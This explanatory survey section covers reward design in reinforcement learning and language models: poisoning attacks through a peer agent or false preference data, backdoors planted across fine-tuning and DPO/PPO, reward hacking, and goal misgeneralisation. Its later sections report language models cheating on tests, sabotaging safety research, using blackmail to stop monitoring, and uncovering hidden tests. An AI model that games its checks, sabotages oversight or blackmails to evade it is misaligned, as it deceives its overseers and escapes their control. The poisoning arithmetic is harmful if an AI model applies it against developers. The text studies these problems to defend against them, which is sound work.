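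### Changing only a peer's behaviour

Some attackers cannot change the rewards but control a peer, another agent that the victim trains with. Gleave and colleagues showed that an opponent can learn to make a fully trained agent fail. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the peer during training to teach the victim a target policy. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the peer's usual policy that makes the target policy outscore the victim's other policies by a margin of ε. Policies that differ only in unvisited states count as the same, as in admissible policy teaching.

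Suppose the peer can play *a* or *b*, and the victim can play *a*, play *b* or do nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, *r* for doing nothing and 0 for a mismatch. Normally, the peer always plays *a*, so the victim does too. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

If the peer plays *a* with probability *x*, the victim earns *x* on average from *a* and 1 − *x* from *b*. One of these is always at least ½, so the attack is possible only if *r* is at least ½ + ε. With *r* = 0.7 and a margin of 0.1, the peer has to play *b* 40 per cent of the time. With *r* = 0.4, the attack fails whatever the peer does, although an attacker who could change rewards would only have to raise *r* to 1 + ε.

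Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard. When every policy visits every state, checking a proposed attack is easy, because it is again enough to compare the target policy with its neighbours. Finding an attack is hard because the peer's actions affect both the victim's rewards and the states the victim visits. The constraints therefore multiply the peer's action probabilities by the share of time the victim spends in each state, which depends on those same probabilities. The problem can be solved efficiently if the peer does not affect the transitions and the target policy always visits every state.

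For the general case, their algorithm calculates the shares of time under the peer's current policy, treats them as fixed, and solves a convex problem for a small change to that policy. It then recalculates the shares and repeats. They tested it in a version of Rakhsha and colleagues' navigation task and in an inventory task where the victim orders stock and the peer creates the demand. It found lower-cost attacks than versions that took large steps or ignored the cost. The cost rose as the required margin increased or as the attacker's control over the peer weakened. At some settings the algorithm found no attack, but this does not prove that the victim is safe, since the algorithm may miss an attack that exists.

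In two further tasks, neural networks controlled both agents. The victim normally moves to a goal, and the attacker wanted it to stop a certain distance from that goal. The attacker trained the peer against a simulated victim that kept learning, then tested the peer on newly trained victims. When the attacker gave enough weight to success, the trained peer brought victims closer to the target policy than peers with simple fixed strategies did. Training the simulated victim mattered when the agents moved along a line, but when they moved in a plane, an untrained simulated victim with random settings worked about as well.

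## How much of this carries over to language models trained on rewards?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. After training it on a large body of text, developers often train it further with rewards. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action and the model is a stochastic policy. The task has only one step, so an answer's Q-value is its reward. A designer can still give a chosen answer a higher reward than any other by a margin, but this achieves less than it did with most of the earlier agents, because developers usually do not train the model to maximise reward alone.

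### The pull of the reference model

Developers want to change some of a model's habits and keep the rest. They therefore penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the answer and π<sub>ref</sub> for the reference model, they look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

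Both averages run over the answers that π gives. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of that distance. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best policy for this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

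The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(*r*/β), then divides by Z(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving it for *r* and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(*x*) minus β times the divergence between π and π\*. The policy affects only the divergence, which is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Z(*x*) cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. If answer *a* has a reward *m* higher than answer *b*, then

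$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=e^{m/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(b\mid x)}.$$

A margin of *m* multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by exp(*m*/β). With *m* = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds rise about 22,000-fold. But if the reference model gives the chosen answer one time in a million, and every other answer has a reward exactly 1 lower, the trained model gives it only about 2 per cent of the time. The designer needs a margin of 1.38 to raise this to 50 per cent and 1.84 to raise it to 99 per cent.

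An agent that takes the best action would need only a positive margin, however small, but here the margin has to make up for how unlikely the answer was to begin with. (Wu and colleagues' agent with a bonus for randomness behaves the same way if there is only one state, with a reference policy that picks every action equally often.) The penalty also makes the scale of the rewards matter. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, whereas without the penalty it would change nothing.

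Any particular wording of a long answer is extremely unlikely. If the reference model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10<sup>−30</sup>, and the designer needs a margin of 6.9 to make the trained model give that answer half the time. But designers seldom care about exact wording. If many answers are acceptable and all get the same reward, the margin needed depends on their combined reference probability, so it is smaller than for any one of them.

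A finite reward cannot reduce a positive probability to zero, so training never leaves only one possible answer. It also cannot raise a probability of zero, so *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) requires the reference model to give every answer a positive probability.

The KL penalty reverses an earlier result. When an agent maximises reward alone, a reward can make any deterministic policy the unique optimum, but no stochastic one. With the penalty, any policy that gives every answer a positive probability can be the unique optimum. The designer achieves this by setting the reward to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the target probability to the reference probability. The optimum can approach a deterministic policy but never equal one.

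The formula describes where ideal training would end. A real model learns from answers it has sampled, so if an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, training may stop long before the model samples it and receives the reward.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to such comparisons. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))</sup>). They then train the language model on the fitted reward, with the KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. It uses the formula for π\* to write each difference in reward in terms of the language model's probabilities, and fits those probabilities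 to the comparisons. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, DPO's main drawback is that it can learn only from preference data, while other methods can use any reward.

An attacker can alter a learned reward by adding false comparisons to the data before the reward is fitted. Suppose 1,000 honest comparisons prefer *a* to *b*, 2,000 false ones prefer *b*, and the learner fits this pair separately from all others. The fitted reward of *b* then exceeds that of *a* by log 2, or 0.69. An agent that took the best answer would switch to *b* as soon as the false comparisons outnumbered the honest ones. A language model trained with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 would instead multiply the reference model's odds of *b* over *a* by 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000. DPO gives the same result because it fits the same reward difference.

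### How many false comparisons impose a policy?

Real learners generalise from one comparison to others, so an attacker may not have to outvote honest people on every pair. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) treats such an attack as policy teaching with a new quantity to minimise, the number of comparisons that the attacker adds. The learner's final policy must come within a fixed distance of the target policy.

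Their attacker knows the environment, the learner and the honest data, and can find a pair of answers with any required difference in features. Rewards are linear in the features, with weights ω, and policies with a KL penalty or under DPO are log-linear, meaning that the logarithms of their odds are linear too. The learner also pays a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of its weights, which keeps the weights small. If there are no honest data, the number of comparisons needed to teach the weights ω is at most

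$$\frac{\lambda\,\lVert\omega\rVert^2}{0.278},$$

rounded up. The number 0.278 is the most that one comparison can contribute towards overcoming the penalty. (It is the largest value of *x*/(1 + *e<sup>x</sup>*).) With λ = 1 and weights of length 3, the attacker needs 33 comparisons. Weights twice as long need 130.

The requirement on the weights depends on the learner. Without a KL penalty, the learner takes the best deterministic policy. For this case, Nika and colleagues use Rakhsha and colleagues' neighbour test to require that the target policy lead by a score margin of ε. The number of comparisons then grows at most quadratically with ε and linearly with the number of state-action pairs. Because this learner maximises exactly, the attacker can choose a tiny margin, which reduces the bound to a single comparison. This low bound reflects the learner's lack of defences and other evidence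 more than the strength of the attack.

Honest data raise the bound a great deal. For a one-step task with a KL penalty and *n* honest comparisons, it becomes (λ‖ω‖² + 2*n*‖ω‖)/0.278. With 1,000 honest comparisons and the same weights of length 3, that is about 21,600 instead of 33. It is an upper bound, so a cheaper attack may exist. (The construction given for learners without a KL penalty repeats a single comparison that pulls the weights straight towards the target. It balances the honest data exactly only if their combined pull lies along the same line, so with honest data the formulas are a better guide to growth than to exact numbers.)

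For DPO the count depends on the distance between the weights of the target policy, θ<sub>†</sub>, and those of the reference model, θ<sub>ref</sub>. With no honest data and a very small tolerance, it is close to

$$\frac{\lambda\,\lVert\theta_\dagger-\theta_{\rm ref}\rVert^2}{0.278}.$$

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to training with a reward model, as the target policy gets further from the reference model. The comparison is informative only if the target is far from the reference model or there is little honest data, because otherwise their lower bound for DPO is zero or negative.

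Much of the difference in how many comparisons an attacker needs comes from giving both learners the same penalty λ. If the reward and the policy use the same features, the reward weights that produce the target policy are β(θ<sub>†</sub> − θ<sub>ref</sub>). With β = 0.1 and a distance of 30 between θ<sub>†</sub> and θ<sub>ref</sub>, the reward weights have length 3, so an attacker needs 33 comparisons against the reward model and more than 3,200 against DPO. But a penalty of λ on the policy's weights is equivalent to a penalty of λ/β² on the reward's weights, which is a hundred times stronger here. If the DPO learner used a λ of 0.01, the attacker would need only about 33 comparisons against it too. The theorem therefore shows that a strong penalty makes the attack harder, not that DPO has an inherent advantage.

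### Poisoning several stages of training

Experiments on actual language models suggest the opposite. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, cite earlier work that found DPO more vulnerable than PPO, the standard algorithm for training a model against a separate reward model. Their own results agree, but they studied backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger, rather than attacks that replace a model's whole policy.

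An attacker can poison much less of the data by using a trigger. Honest data contain no examples with the trigger, so they don't directly contradict the false ones. That is probably why poisoning a few per cent of the data can be enough, whereas in the example with 1,000 honest comparisons the attacker had to outvote all of them.

Developers usually train a model in stages, with data from different sources. The model first learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, then trains on preference data with DPO or PPO. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned each stage alone and then several together, in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 24,500 fine-tuning examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and a public dataset of human preferences about harmlessness. An attack succeeded if the finished model complied with a harmful request when the trigger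 was present, as judged by manual inspection.

Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time straight after fine-tuning, but DPO or PPO on unpoisoned data then brought the success rate close to zero. With DPO as the second stage, poisoning 1.5 per cent of the preference data alone gave a success rate of 92.8 per cent in the smallest model, and splitting the 1.5 percentage points between the two stages gave 100 per cent. The percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples was not held fixed. Half a per cent of the refusals is only about 22 examples. With PPO, poisoning either the fine-tuning data alone or 5 per cent of the preference data alone had almost no effect. Poisoning both worked in the larger models but not in the smallest.

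Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion, because a developer who tests each stage separately would underestimate the danger. They leave a theoretical account to later work, but the odds formula suggests one. Poisoned fine-tuning raises the reference probability of the harmful answer, poisoned preferences raise its reward, and the formula multiplies the two effects. With *m* = 1 and β = 0.1, an answer that starts at one in a million ends at 2 per cent, but one that starts at 1 per cent ends above 99. If an unpoisoned reward model instead gives the harmful answer a reward 1 lower than the alternative, a starting probability of 90 per cent falls to about 0.04 per cent.

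The study concludes that honest preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, but its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence for the combined effect. In the successful combinations, poisoned preference training came directly after poisoned fine-tuning, with no honest stage in between that could have removed the backdoor. When Sanderson and colleagues added an honest DPO stage between the two, it largely suppressed the backdoor, and a poisoned reward model could not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO was more durable and survived into PPO.

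The strongest results also require one attacker to control two stages and use the same trigger in both. When independent attackers used different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, but the fine-tuning trigger's effect was small under DPO and too small to measure under PPO. When a prompt contained both triggers, the later attack dominated.

Another way to prevent this kind of attack is to stop using preference labels. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a rule that a program can check and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Sanderson and colleagues argue that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. They note an exception that Blagoev and colleagues found in decentralised training, where untrusted computers generate some of the answers and an attacker can supply poisoned ones directly.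 The argument rests on GRPO's design, not on an experiment, and covers only attacks through preference labels. An attacker can still poison fine-tuning data, and a checkable rule can still reward the wrong thing even without an attack.

### When is an imperfect reward safe to maximise?

So far, the designer of the reward has set the margin. A developer may reward the right answer more than the alternatives in every case they thought of and still get behaviour they did not want, because the reward only approximates what they care about. A model that collects the reward while failing at the intended task is usually said to be reward hacking.

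*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a strict standard for safety. An original and a designed reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the score under the designed reward while lowering it under the original. They are unhackable if no such switch exists.

They prove that, if all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is again because scores are linear in occupancy. If the two rewards point in different directions, some small change in policy raises one score and lowers the other, and the set of all stochastic policies includes that change.

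One of Skalse and colleagues' examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, this reward is unhackable. Leaving out the kitchen changes the difference in value between two policies by at most 1, and whenever the reward ranks one policy above another, the gap is at least 1. If the owner rewards only the attic, the reward becomes hackable, because the robot would prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

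The omission in the first designed reward is no longer harmless if the robot can act at random. Under that reward, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen every time scores 0, but the owner values these at 0.5 and 1. The ranking is reversed, so the reward is hackable.

The theorem still applies when the policies are limited to those within a fixed distance of the best score, or to those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets allow small changes in every direction. It does not apply to a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. For any original reward and any finite set whose policies do not all have the same occupancy measure, Skalse and colleagues prove that some designed reward is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the original does or making them all tie. But language models are stochastic, and training changes their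 probabilities gradually, so the finite result offers little reassurance about them.

This definition of hackability is much stricter than a designer usually needs. Every successful design in the earlier sections counts as hackable, because making a new policy best reverses how the original reward ranked it against the old best policy. Often that reversal was the designer's whole purpose. Potential-based shaping is unhackable only because it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

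The definition of hacking also treats every reversal as equally serious, however small the loss and however unlikely the policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably too strict. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might ignore a policy that solves climate change, and that would count as hacking even though no one would expect the robot to find such a policy. The theorem covers only finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current step. A hackable reward also need not lead to hacking, since that depends on which policies training passes through.

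*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker standard that fits language models better. It compares the result of training with a base policy, such as typical human driving in one example. The designed reward must be correlated with the original one under that base policy, and it counts as hackable only if its optimal policy earns less original reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its repaired rewards are not hackable, which would almost never be possible under Skalse and colleagues' definition. However, a model can meet this standard and still fall far short of the best policy.

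### Policies that agree during training

Even a reward that is right in every training state cannot create a score margin between two policies that differ only in states that training never visits. The earlier sections could treat such policies as the same, but a language model reaches those states when users send it prompts that training did not include.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one form of the difference, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that the usual remedies may then make matters worse, because an agent with a better model of the world would pursue the wrong goal more effectively. It also reports a conjecture that InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, gave competent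 answers to questions about committing crimes because of goal misgeneralisation and not because its reward was wrong.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn almost the same reward, although only the first is the intended goal.

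Their first theorem gives a condition under which training allows the wrong goal. Suppose each policy's return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. If mazes where the two goals differ make up at most a share ε of training, some policy within that margin pursues the corner perfectly. For instance, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of mazes after training, and missing it lowers the return by more than 0.5 each time, the same policy loses more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that training could end with such a policy, but not that it will.

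As with other rarely visited states, the designer has to increase the reward at stake or arrange more visits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues arrange more visits by having an adversary choose the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. The agent learns to keep that shortfall, its regret, as small as possible. The researchers prove that any policy within ε of the best under this objective is within ε of the best return on every mixture of mazes. A policy that can see which maze it is in can have zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each maze.

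The guarantee holds only if an adversary can find the revealing mazes, training can include them, and the reward is correct in them. The last condition is hard to meet because designers are most likely to get the reward wrong in unusual situations. In experiments with grid worlds, training on randomly drawn mazes led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing methods based on regret were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but they did not prevent it in every case. For a language model, nobody has a list of all possible prompts for the adversary to choose from.

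### Hacked tests and what else they teach

Recent experiments on language models combine the two problems. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks whose tests had loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes and then misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research, as Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). This spread from one narrow fault to general misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

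Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model of 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail but a cheating one could pass. The prompt included hints about the loopholes. The reward ranked cheating above honest work on every problem and, as reward design predicts, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training.

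Jose and Stastny tested the trained models on situations that were not in the training tasks: conversations designed to bring out misconduct, a scenario in which a model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and another in which it could frame a colleague for an offence. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and training on a version of the tasks without the loopholes kept it low.

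They then kept the reward but changed the training prompt to say that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Models trained with the same reward had therefore behaved much the same on the training problems but very differently elsewhere, and measuring a margin on the training problems could not have revealed that difference.

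The evidence that inoculation works is mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute also studied how misalignment spreads in models trained outside a company's production process (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). Jose and Stastny, who used some of their tests, report that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tried. The technique's effect may depend on the model, the prompt or the training tasks, and these studies do not settle which. Inoculation also leaves the cheating in place, so a developer who wants working code still has to repair the tests.

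In their main experiment, Jose and Stastny tried a more ambitious remedy. An inoculation prompt has to be present throughout training, so they tried to give the model the same belief in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults, then ran the same training on the faulty tests. Before the training on faulty tests, the model described reward hacking favourably and defended its view in debate. Afterwards, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with individual runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

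Documents of this kind could steer later behaviour when they created a new association, for example between reward hacking and a particular ethical view, but not when they had to override an existing one. Jose and Stastny did only four or five runs of each kind, all with one base model, and the documents alone had already raised misalignment on the monitoring scenario. The difference remained when they left that scenario out. A developer who had only questioned the model about its beliefs would have expected the opposite result.

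Models also cheat when researchers have not trained them to. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In some attempts, the model uncovered hidden tests or extracted the expected answer from hidden code. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

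| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last rows judge the same behaviour by the intended task and by the score that the model could obtain. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measure of the model's ability, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation measured behaviour after training, so it cannot show which rewards, if any, produced it. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

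In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. METR's findings make that harder to maintain for software tasks. METR still found some reassurance in them, because the cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught related incidents inside the company, which suggests that it might also catch worse behaviour. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since penalising that reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions. For the same reason, METR would not necessarily be reassured if a later model cheated less often. A reward that penalises only the cheating that monitors detect gives honest work no margin over undetected cheating.
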